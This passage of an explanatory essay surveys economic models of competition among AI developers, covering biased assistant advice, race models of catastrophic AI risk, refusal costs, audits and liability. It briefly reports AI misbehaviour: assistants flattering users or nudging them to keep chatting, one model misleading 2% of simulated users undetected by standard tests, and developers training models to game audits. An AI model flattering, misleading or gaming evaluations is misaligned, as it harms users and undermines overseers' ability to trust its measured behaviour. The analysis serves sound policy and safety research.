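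This theorem also requires the user and the assistant to talk until their beliefs nearly agree. By the theorem's formula, keeping the losses other than 2ε down to 0.3 with ten actions would take more than 10²⁵ rounds of conversation. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem about choosing a single assistant is closer to how most people use AI assistants. It also describes an employer that tries several assistants and then signs a contract with one. The theorem compares the user's results with those she would get from an aligned assistant that has the same evidence as the providers, so the guarantee is worth little on subjects the providers know little about. The user also has to work out correctly how well she would do, on average, with each assistant.

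### Testing whether biases cancel

To test whether the main condition is plausible, Collina and colleagues used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score each one as an ordinary person would, and treated the scores as the user's values. Another model rephrased the instructions in 100 ways, and the scores from each version represented an imperfectly aligned provider. The best weighted combination of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider's.

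When the user's values were average human film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the reduction was 71–75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. A simple average of the providers did worse than the best single provider, so the reduction depended on finding good weights. The theorems don't require anyone to find such weights, because if they exist, providers pursuing their own interests produce the result.

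Their last test used OpinionQA, a set of answers to American opinion polls, with individual respondents as the users and nine language models as the providers. The best weighted combination of models matched respondents' opinions more closely than the best single model, and the match generally improved as more models became available.

These tests show that errors often partly cancel, but they are weaker evidence about companies with commercial aims. Rephrasing instructions produces accidental differences, whereas companies that earn money in the same way may all be biased in the same direction. The tests also measured average error, while the theorems depend on the largest error across all actions and possible facts. One rare but serious disagreement could therefore greatly weaken the guarantee while barely changing the average.

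Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicted, and usually better. In most cases, moving from one provider to two significantly improved the user's outcome, which is encouraging for a market with only a few leading developers.

### When providers share a bias

Suppose a user has received an answer and has to decide whether to continue the session. In half of cases, continuing is worth 0.6 to her and stopping is worth 0.5. In the other half, the values are reversed. The providers know which case she is in, but both earn more from longer use, so they add 0.2 to the value of continuing.

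| What is best for the user | What she does | Value to her | Value to each provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Continues | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Continuing | Stops | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stopping | Continues | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Stopping | Stops | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If both assistants always encourage her to continue, and she follows that advice, she averages 0.55 and each provider gets 0.75. If one provider makes its assistant honest, she switches to it and averages 0.60, but that provider's value falls to 0.70. Neither provider has a reason to change, so the bad advice is an equilibrium.

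The drug companies' biases cancelled because a sale for one was a loss for the other. Here, every weighted average of the two providers' utilities overvalues continuing by 0.2. The constant c can split this error evenly between the two actions, but ε is still 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees the user only 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, less than she gets from assistants that always give the same advice.

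An interest that providers share causes this problem only if it favours some of the user's actions over others. If both receive a fixed monthly fee whatever the user does, the constant c absorbs it. One provider with the opposite bias can solve the problem. For example, a company that charges a flat fee and pays for its own computing may prefer short sessions. If it subtracts 0.2 from the value of continuing, the average of its value and that of either other provider is exactly the user's value.

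Flattery could also be a bias that all developers share. If people return more often to assistants that take their side, every developer has some interest in encouraging users to believe they are right, though experiments have produced mixed results on how much flattery people want.

The model also leaves out real developers' incentive to attract users. Suppose each user is worth an extra r to the provider she chooses, and users choose the provider with better advice, splitting evenly if there is no difference. A provider that switched to honest advice would get 0.70 + r, compared with 0.75 + r/2 if it stayed biased, so it would do better by switching if r were above 0.10. Even when the biases don't cancel and the theorem offers no useful guarantee, developers may therefore give good advice if they want users badly enough and users can tell which assistant serves them better.

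### Many users and personalised assistants

A model with a single user can represent many users only if they all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users with different aims, each of whom picks one provider. It compares two kinds of market. In one, providers can tailor their assistant to each user, as OpenAI can when ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations. In the other, each provider offers everyone the same assistant, as with an open-weight model.

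Their basic condition again concerns a weighted average. A provider's total value has to be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's value has to be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. Only some of the providers have to satisfy this, so the result still holds if a new provider with unusual aims enters.

If providers can tailor their assistants to each user, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as she would with an assistant aligned to her alone. The aligned assistant in this comparison uses only the information that the providers share, because a provider can't match an offer based on something that only its rival knows. Tailoring helps because a provider can make a better offer to one user without changing what it offers anyone else.

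When everyone has to get the same assistant, the basic condition is no longer enough. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example of two providers and two users. Suppose the users are rival shops, each trying to predict which of 100 products will sell. Stocking the right product is worth 1 to a shop, stocking the wrong one is worth 0, and stocking nothing is worth 0.02. A guess is right only 1% of the time, so a shop without information stocks nothing.

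Both providers know the right product. Provider 1 gains 0.25 if Shop 1 picks that product, perhaps because the provider owns a stake in that shop, and 0.75 if Shop 2 stocks nothing. Provider 2 has the same interests with the shops swapped.

| What the assistants reveal | Value to each shop | Value to each provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| The right product, to both shops | 1 | 0.25 |

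If neither assistant reveals anything useful, neither provider wants to change its assistant, because helping its favoured shop would also help the other one. The shops get 0.02 when they could have had 1. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because if both assistants revealed the answer, neither provider could hide it by changing its own assistant. Competition therefore allows a good outcome here but doesn't guarantee it.

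With tailored assistants, Provider 1 can tell Shop 1 the answer but not Shop 2, which raises Provider 1's value from 0.75 to 1. Provider 2 has the same incentive to inform Shop 2. Both shops therefore learn the answer, and each provider ends up with 0.25, less than if both had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 finding by the economists Thisse and Vives that firms able to charge each customer a different price can compete their prices down to cost, even though all would earn more if none did so.

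A stronger condition restores the guarantee when everyone gets the same assistant. Each relevant provider's value has to be roughly a weighted sum of the users' values, with no negative weights, so that no provider gains when a user fails. A single conversation rule also has to be best for every user, which is true if the assistant can reveal everything it knows.

Even then, one new user can undo the guarantee for existing users. In one of the paper's examples, a provider gives its only user full information, which is worth 1 to her. Then a second user arrives, whom the provider would rather keep uninformed. Because both users get the same assistant, the provider stops informing either of them, and the first user's value falls to 2/3. With tailored assistants, the first user would keep her original guarantee.

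Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, this time with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted combinations of models matched the groups' opinions better than the best single model, although some groups were consistently harder to match. Among political groups, people who described themselves as very conservative were the hardest. The error was about 30–40% larger for the stronger condition. Many individual models gave almost no weight to at least one group, but having two or three models to choose from greatly reduced this problem.

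Personalisation helps users in this model because they correctly recognise which assistant is best for them. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement did not recognise what was best for them, and personalisation made them worse off.

### When better predictions serve fewer people

In the next model, providers aim to attract as many users as possible rather than to influence what people do, and users go to whichever provider gives the right answer for them. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that better technology can still leave more users without a right answer.

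The simplest example has three providers and 1,000 users, of whom 600 need the answer "yes" and 400 need "no". The providers can't tell the users apart, so each has to give everyone the same answer. If all three answered "yes", each would get a third of the users, or about 333. A provider that switched to "no" would get the 400 who need that answer, so one switches, and the other two share the remaining 600. Every user can now find a provider that is right for them, although any single provider is wrong for at least 400 people.

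Now suppose better technology lets providers sort users into two groups of 500. In one group, 300 need "no" and 200 need "yes". In the other, 400 need "yes" and 100 need "no". A single provider could reduce its errors from 400 to 300 by giving each group its majority answer.

With three providers, both answers remain available in the first group, because a provider gets more users by serving the minority of 200 than by taking a third of the 500. In the second group, a provider that answered "no" would get only 100 users, while one that answers "yes" like its rivals gets about 167. All three therefore answer "yes", and 100 people can't get the right answer from any provider.

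| What providers know about users | Errors by the best single provider | Users whom none of three competitors serves correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 0 |
| Which of two groups they belong to | 300 | 100 |

With only two possible answers and m equally well-known providers, a minority gets its answer only if it makes up more than 1/m of its group. Six providers would serve the neglected 20% in the example, because one-sixth is about 17%. Perfect information would also solve the problem, since providers could give every user the right answer. Users lose out when providers know enough to agree on a standard answer but too little to identify the exceptions.

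Even after the improvement, three competitors fail only 100 people, while a single provider would fail 300, so the example doesn't support monopoly. It shows that we can't judge from a gain in one model's accuracy whether users across the whole market are better off.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals when they simulated competing image classifiers built on five existing neural networks. In one test, users were better served when all three providers used the network VGG16 than when all three used AlexNet, even though a single provider would have made more mistakes with VGG16.

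Unlike these classifiers, an assistant can ask a follow-up question to find out whether someone is an exception, or give both answers and explain when each applies. The model fits better when a user asks a short question and expects one definite reply. It also assumes that users keep trying providers until they find the right one, but most people use a single assistant.

### When another model or platform doesn't help

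Many people use models through products made by companies other than the developer. The design tool Canva, for example, includes image models from other developers, and its users don't choose the model. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies markets in which platforms each pick one model from a shared pool, and users then pick the platform whose model suits them best. A platform's payoff depends on how many users it attracts and how well its model serves them.

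One example has two platforms, two models and two equally large groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B. Model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. In equilibrium, one platform offers Model 1 and attracts group A, while the other offers Model 2 and attracts group B. Users' average score is (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85.

Wei and colleagues then add a third model to the pool. Both platforms adopt it, and the average falls to 0.84. A model that scored 0.91 with group A and 0.77 with group B, for example, would have this effect:

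| Choices of the two platforms | Group A's score | Group B's score | Average | Platform payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 and Model 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.45 and 0.40 |
| Model 3 and Model 2 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.855 | 0.455 and 0.40 |
| Model 3 and Model 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.42 and 0.42 |

The platform serving group A adopts Model 3 because it is slightly better for that group. If the market stopped there, users would gain. But the other platform earns only 0.40 from group B with Model 2, and can earn 0.42 by switching to Model 3 and taking half of all users. Group B, which is half the market, then loses access to the model it liked best, even though that model still exists.

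The loss in this example is small, and the example shows only that a new model can reduce welfare, not that it usually does. The loss depends on each platform offering only one model. A marketplace such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds, would let group B keep using Model 2.

Wei and colleagues also work out when a majority is large enough for every platform to offer the same model. Suppose one model beats all others by at least ρ with the largest group of users, while its scores with everyone else differ from its rivals' by at most Γ. All platforms choosing that model is an equilibrium if the largest group's share of users is at least:

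1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ)

The group has to make up two-thirds of users if ρ and Γ are equal, but only half if the model's advantage with that group is twice Γ. A small advantage with the majority can therefore outweigh a comparable disadvantage with everyone else.

Adding platforms doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The platforms may all choose the same model, as before, or they may never reach an equilibrium. In some markets, each platform's best response gives another platform a reason to change its model, so the choices cycle. Users would then see frequent model changes without lasting improvement.

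### Whether users can judge what they get

The models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions about what providers want, what they can offer, and how users choose.

| Model | What providers want | What they can offer | How users choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collina and colleagues | Users to take particular actions | Any conversation, including one that reveals everything | By the expected value of the advice, which they judge correctly |
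| Jagadeesan and colleagues | As many users as possible | One answer for all users who look alike | By finding a provider that is right for them |
| Wei and colleagues | Users, with more credit for serving them well | One model from a shared pool | By going to the platform whose model suits them best |

In the two less favourable models, users make good choices, but no provider offers what a minority of them need because serving that minority isn't profitable. In the models by Collina and colleagues, providers could give every user the best possible advice, and whether they do depends on users recognising it. The favourable result therefore requires much more of users, who have to judge the quality of advice about facts they don't know.

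Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users make the best possible use of assistants and draw correct conclusions from what they learn. They also assume that providers can't change their conversation rule once users have seen it. This second assumption is reasonable for a model with fixed weights, but developers regularly update their assistants, so a user who has tested one carefully may soon be using a different version.

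The drug example shows what happens when users are less perceptive. Suppose half of all doctors use each assistant, and both assistants always recommend their sponsor's drug. Provider 2's average value across all patients is 0.55. If it made its assistant completely honest, it would get 0.60 from its existing doctors and from those who noticed the improvement and switched, but only 0.35 from those who stayed with its rival. The change would benefit the provider only if more than 60% of the rival's doctors noticed and switched. The provider would give up less by taking a smaller step towards honesty, but fewer doctors would notice it.

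If doctors can't tell whether a patient got the right drug even after treatment, the quality of the advice is a credence attribute. No doctor would then switch providers because of the advice's quality, so neither provider would gain by becoming honest, even though their biases cancel exactly.

Doctors might instead choose the assistant whose answers they find most reassuring. Providers would then compete to be reassuring, and patients would get no protection from the theorems, which assume that doctors choose the assistant whose advice is best.

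## Why markets reward safety less reliably than quality

Competition gives developers a good reason to fix faults that make users leave, but many safety failures don't drive users away. A doctor who chooses the most reassuring assistant may never find out that it recommended the wrong drug. If the same assistant were slow or kept crashing, she would notice on the first day and could switch.

### Three kinds of safety failure

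Users notice some failures, such as an assistant deleting the wrong files. Others, such as unsound medical advice, involve credence attributes, which users can't judge even after using the product. Still others are externalities, which harm people other than the user, such as the victim of a convincing fraudulent email that an assistant helped write.

Suppose a developer could spend $1 million a year to prevent 10,000 failures that each do $500 of harm. Doing so would be worthwhile for society, since it would prevent $5 million of harm. Suppose also that 60% of users who discover a failure leave, and that the developer loses $200 in profit for each user who leaves.

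| Kind of failure | Users who discover it | Users who leave | Developer's loss | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user notices | 10,000 | 6,000 | $1,200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Only 5% of affected users find out | 500 | 300 | $60,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Someone else is harmed | 0 | 0 | $0 | $5,000,000 |

A developer interested only in profit would make the repair in the first case but not in the other two, although the harm is the same in all three. The decision is close even in the first case. If 40% of users left instead of 60%, the developer would lose $800,000, which is less than the repair would cost. If rivals had the same fault, some of their dissatisfied users would replace those who left, and the loss would be even smaller.

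One failure can belong to all three groups. When an assistant writes an online shop's software and leaves a security hole in it, the owner may see only that the shop works. If thieves later steal customers' card numbers, the harm falls on the customers too, who never chose the assistant.

Preventing harm to others can mean disappointing the user. Someone who asks an assistant for a fraudulent email and gets one has no reason to complain. A refusal protects the intended victim, but the user decides whether to keep using the assistant.

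### What refusals cost a developer

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large collections of conversations to estimate how refusals affect users of 15 models. A model's replies are partly random, so it sometimes refuses one user's request and answers another user's nearly identical one. Comparing what those users did next separates the effect of the refusal from differences between people who ask for dangerous things and people who don't.

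For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to re-engage. The others showed no clear effect. In one case users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, apparently because persistent users were retrying the request. Continuing a conversation is therefore an imperfect sign of satisfaction, and ending a conversation is different from cancelling a subscription.

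The total loss in re-engagement depends on how often an assistant refuses requests. If it refuses 2% of them and each refusal lowers re-engagement by ten percentage points, average re-engagement falls by only 0.2 points, which a developer could easily accept. But a user whose work often involves sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, might be refused every day.

The wording of a refusal also affects how users react. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a user study in which, compared with full compliance, direct refusals produced the most negative reactions and partial compliance, where the assistant answers some of the request, produced the least negative. The assistant's response explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgments, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. People who see an assistant's answer may therefore give little weight to the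 user's intent, which often determines whether the answer is dangerous.

An assistant can also decline because it doesn't know the answer, and users can then be less satisfied with it than with one that never refuses. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that explaining infrequent refusals of this kind raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants' average satisfaction with all the responses they received stayed slightly below that of people whose assistant never refused.

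Developers can make refusals less frustrating, without giving dangerous help, by offering better explanations and partial answers. Competition is useful here because many refusals are unnecessary and users are right to dislike them. But an angry user's rating looks the same whether the assistant refused to explain a common medicine or to help poison someone. For example, Meta's reward model based on heart emojis gave lower scores even to some justified refusals.

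### Why the usual incentives are weak

Most industries have ways of making unsafe products expensive for their makers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, divide these into market forces, liability law and regulation. They argue that the same incentives apply to AI companies but seem weaker than in other industries.

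Markets reward safety when buyers know how safe a product is, because buyers will refuse an unsafe one or pay less for it, and its maker's reputation will suffer. If buyers can't tell, they won't pay more for a safer product, so a company that spends more on safety can't charge more to cover its higher costs. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate.

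Buyers who wait to see which systems cause accidents find out only after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their systems are either, since neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. A company that overestimates how safe its system is will invest too little in safety, even if its customers would gladly pay for more.

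Market incentives for safety are even weaker when the harm falls on third parties. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend before trial. The court buys the software, but bias in it mostly hurts defendants.

Liability law can make a company pay for such harm, but only if a victim can show who caused it. That is hard when the harm, such as a general loss of trust in online information, is spread over millions of people and has many causes. A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $10 million, so spending $50 million to remove the risk would not make financial sense for the developer.

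Regulation can fill these gaps, but regulators face the same shortage of information. If they misjudge a risk, their rules may be too strict or too lax. Companies can also move to countries with weaker rules.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case. They don't believe the assumption, since the people who run and staff AI companies generally also want to avoid hurting anyone. Their argument gives a reason to expect companies to underinvest in safety, but how much depends on how strongly that concern influences decisions when money is at stake.

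### Racing to be first

Competition can reduce safety even when a developer knows the risk and would itself suffer from a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and when e = 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

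Suppose there are two teams, μ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so its expected payoff rises by 0.01 × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.01/2. The two effects balance at s = 1/2, so a disaster happens half the time.

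With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time. The extra danger now costs a team 0.01/5, and the balance falls to s = 1/5. The general formula for n teams is:

safety = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More competitors therefore mean less safety, because each one bears a smaller share of the risk it creates. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas at μ = 1, including to cases where teams have more information.

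| What the teams know | Risk with two teams, e = 1 | With five teams, e = 1 | With two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Information about capability raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak has to cut precautions to have any chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so the leader takes larger risks the closer its nearest rival is.

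Both results have exceptions. In the last column, publishing everyone's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

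Later work is more favourable to openness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a 2022 study which found that making capabilities public reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The 2013 model is therefore not enough to show that public rankings such as Arena make AI more dangerous. Arena shows developers how close their rivals are, but its scores measure what voters like, which may be a poor guide to who is close to building a dangerous system.

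The race also has a single winner, unlike the market for assistants, where subscriptions come up for renewal every month and a developer that launches second can still win customers. Askell and colleagues accept that companies sometimes do better by entering a market late, and that the pressure to cut corners is weaker if being first isn't worth much. But they think AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which the pressure never ends.

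The race is a collective problem because every team would prefer a safer race. In the example with two uninformed teams and e = 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both raised their safety from 0.5 to 0.8, each would still win half the time and its payoff would rise to 0.40. A team that did so alone would win only about a quarter of the time, and its payoff would fall to about 0.20.

Sharing the prize can reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise that the winner will donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, which has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose firms promise half the prize and regard the donated part as 20% as bad as a disaster. With e = 1 and public capabilities, a leader with a lead of 0.3 would raise its safety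 from 0.3 to 0.54. For this to work, firms must believe that a winner powerful enough to ignore the promise would keep it.

### When accidents cost business customers money

Race models concern disasters, but most failures of today's assistants are smaller, and many affect businesses that have built an AI model into their own products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how much safety a market with such customers produces.

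In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies whose customer-service chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much further safety training to do itself, and competes for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, through fines or lost reputation. Tsoy writes a firm's cost for each unit it sells as:

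cost = a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents that more data could prevent, and β sets how quickly data reduces that extra cost. With a = 0.2, b = 0.4 and β = 0.5, a firm with 100 data points has a cost of 0.24. Having 400 points reduces the cost to 0.22, and having 1,600 reduces it only to 0.21.

A firm buys data until the last point costs as much as it saves. Suppose no useful safety data comes from the provider, and let V be the profit a firm loses per unit rise in its cost, divided by the price of a data point. The firm then buys:

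n = (β × b × V)^(1/(1 + β))

A firm with V = 5,000 buys 100 points of safety, and a second firm with V = 40,000 buys 400. Seeking profit therefore leads a firm to spend on safety, provided the firm itself pays for accidents. If customers bore three-quarters of the accident costs, b would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the second firm would buy about 159 points instead of 400.

Client firms may invest more in safety than is best for their industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but an offsetting loss for its rivals, so the industry as a whole doesn't benefit from the switch. By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), each buys about 76% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

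This isn't necessarily wasteful, because consumers benefit from the lower costs. When Tsoy adds consumers' gains to profits, firms invest too much only if there are enough firms or their products are similar enough. In the example with five firms, they still invest slightly too little. His main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.

More competition doesn't always mean more safety in this model either. Each firm in a market of five sells less than each firm in a market of two, so it has less to gain from cutting its costs. If substitutability is the same in both markets, it buys about 22% less safety data.

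The provider may invest too little in safety. A safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge them more even if nobody blames it for accidents. But it has to bargain over the price, so it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and its data becomes less useful to the firms at a certain rate (ρ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation). As long as the firms also do their own safety training, the provider buys only a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. If it charged by the token, it would usually buy even less.

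The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each bargains separately and would benefit from what the others paid for. In this range, total safety stays the same because firms make up the difference with their own training. The industry pays more for it, though, because several firms collect data that the provider could have collected once.

Tsoy argues that having several providers would lower fees without changing investment much, as long as switching costs let providers earn something. If firms moved to an open-weight model whose maker did no further safety work, total safety would generally be lower.

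The model's encouraging result applies to failures that cost paying customers money. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and he assumes accidents become steadily rarer as data accumulates, which may not be true of a rare failure that nobody has seen. He also assumes that each firm knows how much its data improves safety.

### When safety makes a model less useful

In Tsoy's model, extra safety data never makes an AI system worse at its job. Other researchers assume it often does. Jensen and colleagues call the performance a developer gives up for safety a "safety tax" and represent it by θ. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is zero or negative, there is no tax, because better systems are no harder to make safe.

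The tax, θ, also determines whether cheaper computing makes a disaster more or less likely. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing used for them, and a developer doubles the computing for both. At θ = 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. At θ = 1.5, they fall by 16%, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety reduces it.

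Companies that have to be more careful about safety give up more performance to achieve it. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) compares an established company, which a scandal would badly damage, with a newcomer that attracts less attention from the public and regulators. Each company divides its training data between examples that teach the most useful answer and examples that teach the safest one. Users choose whichever model performs best.

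If the established company has to use half its data for safety, more data cannot reduce its performance error below a fixed level. That level is 0.5², or 0.25, if the error of a model trained purely for safety is 1. The newcomer can train entirely for performance, so its error shrinks towards zero as its data grows. It can therefore overtake a rival that has unlimited data, even with a limited amount of its own.

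Stricter safety expectations for the established company make it easier for a newcomer to match it. Suppose the established company had to use only 30% of its data for safety, which would give an error of 0.09. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a finding from earlier research on language models that error falls in proportion to 1/N^0.34, where N is the amount of data. At that rate, the newcomer would need about 20 times as much data to match this company as to match one that used half its data for safety.

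The result also partly holds when the established company's data is limited. Once the company has enough data, multiplying it by 16 raises the amount a newcomer needs only about eightfold, within a certain range. Newcomers that also face safety expectations need more data, but they can still enter as long as those expectations are weaker than the ones the established company faces.

Users gain a new competitor this way, and perhaps a more capable assistant, but from a company that has taken less care over safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom for safety. A regulator that applies its rules only to the largest developers could therefore increase competition while reducing safety. The newcomer's advantage may not last, since attracting millions of users will also bring scrutiny from journalists. The model covers market entry but not whether the newcomer survives.

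### Whether safety sells

The optimistic view is that safety is part of what customers buy. Jensen and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is capable and safe, so its maker faces little conflict between the two. An assistant that handles a company's payments may be similar, because the company would notice missing money at once.

Tsoy's cost formula gives an estimate of what such a customer would pay. If safety training cuts a firm's cost per sale from $0.24 to $0.22 and the firm makes a million sales a year, the safer model is worth up to $20,000 more per year to the firm. With equal bargaining power, the provider might get half of that. But the firm will pay for the improvement only if it can measure the model's accident rate before signing the contract, or trusts the provider's figures.

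Businesses do ask for some kinds of safety, and a developer that can't meet a bank's or hospital's requirements for audits and legal liability may lose the contract. But these requirements mostly protect the buyer from leaks and lawsuits, and not necessarily the people its chatbot misleads. Anthropic, which presents itself as especially concerned with safety, had the largest share of the business market in early 2026 by one survey. Its models were also popular for programming, however, so its sales don't show how much customers paid for safety itself. Price can also outweigh safety concerns, as in Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek.

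Consumer behaviour is even harder to interpret. The ChatGPT uninstalls of February 2026 suggest that a company's conduct can affect demand, but those users had learned what to object to from a public scandal. Without such news, people may have no more reason to pay for honesty than the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment had before they learned what they had bought.

A direct test of willingness to pay would offer people two assistants with different prices and verified failure rates. Suppose the safer one costs $2 more a month and lowers the yearly chance of seriously bad advice from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Someone who chooses it pays $24 a year to reduce the risk by half a percentage point, so they value avoiding one such failure at $4,800 or more. The test would have to involve real subscriptions, because people might spend less of their own money than they say they would in a survey.

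Even strong evidence that users will pay for safety would not account for harm to others. A user might pay to be protected from bad medical advice, but someone planning a fraud would pay for an assistant with fewer safeguards. Safety probably sells best where the buyer bears the harm and can measure it, which is more true of some business uses than of everyday conversation.

### What audits, disclosure and liability would change

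An audit can reveal a hidden quality before purchase. In the example at the start of this section, only 300 users left because of the hard-to-detect failure, since only 500 learned that it had affected them. A published audit would reach everybody, including people the failure hadn't affected. If the developer had a million users and each was worth $200, the repair would pay for itself if it kept 5,000 of them, or 0.5%, from leaving because of the audit.

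Developers could publish their own failure rates instead, which is cheaper, but the figures are easier to manipulate. A company that searches hard for failures may also appear less safe than a rival that doesn't search, because it finds more of them. Users can compare figures only if all developers count the same failures in the same way, so disclosure works better when it is compulsory and an outsider checks it.

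Auditors still need something reliable to measure. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed the harmful behaviour of a model that misled only 2% of its simulated users. If customers started choosing assistants by their audit scores, developers would have a reason to train for the audit, as they already do for public rankings. Changing the tests and keeping some of them secret would make such training harder.

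Audits do less to prevent harm to people other than customers, since customers may keep using an assistant after reading that it is good at writing fraudulent emails. Liability has a larger effect on this kind of harm. The repair in the example costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm, so it becomes profitable once victims can expect to recover more than 20% of their losses from the developer. If only one victim in ten could trace the harm to the assistant, ordinary compensation would total $500,000, which is less than the repair costs. A court could make up for this by awarding victims more than they lost, but it would have to be confident that the developer was at fault.

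Liability also helps with failures users notice, because a user who doesn't bother to switch assistants may still sue over a large loss. It does little about failures they don't detect, unless an audit gives them evidence.

How the law divides liability between the provider and the client firm may matter less than expected. In Tsoy's model, changing the split without changing the total leaves safety spending the same, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. Adding liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety, but it also makes the business less profitable, which discourages investment. Safety improves if training can prevent most of the accidents the added liability covers. Fines work in a similar way. In the earlier example, a fine that raised b from 0.1 back to 0.4 would raise a firm's safety data from about 159 points to 400.

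Minimum safety standards don't depend on customers or victims noticing anything. In Tsoy's model, they never reduce total safety investment. A moderate standard for the provider can also raise the industry's profits, because it makes the provider do safety work that the firms all wanted but wouldn't jointly pay for. If a standard is too strict, firms may stop using the provider's AI model, or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and notes that Laufer and colleagues, using an earlier model, found that weak safety rules could backfire.

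Standards also address the race. The two teams that would both prefer a safety level of 0.8 can't trust each other to keep to it, but they could agree to it if an auditor checked both. Askell and colleagues make the same argument about drug companies, which gain a great deal from being first but still don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have made drug companies bear more of the cost of failures.

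The timing of a rule matters most for the largest risks. A court can't recover $1 trillion from a company worth $10 billion, and a fine has no effect on a company that a disaster has already destroyed. An inspection before release can prevent the disaster if the inspectors know what to look for.

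## What developers have done about safety while competing

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safety policies to take into account rivals that were less careful. Both also delayed or restricted some of their own models, although the leading US developers rarely led one another by more than a few months. Nearly all the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, which want the public to see them as careful and investors to see them as moving fast.

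### Policies that make allowance for rivals

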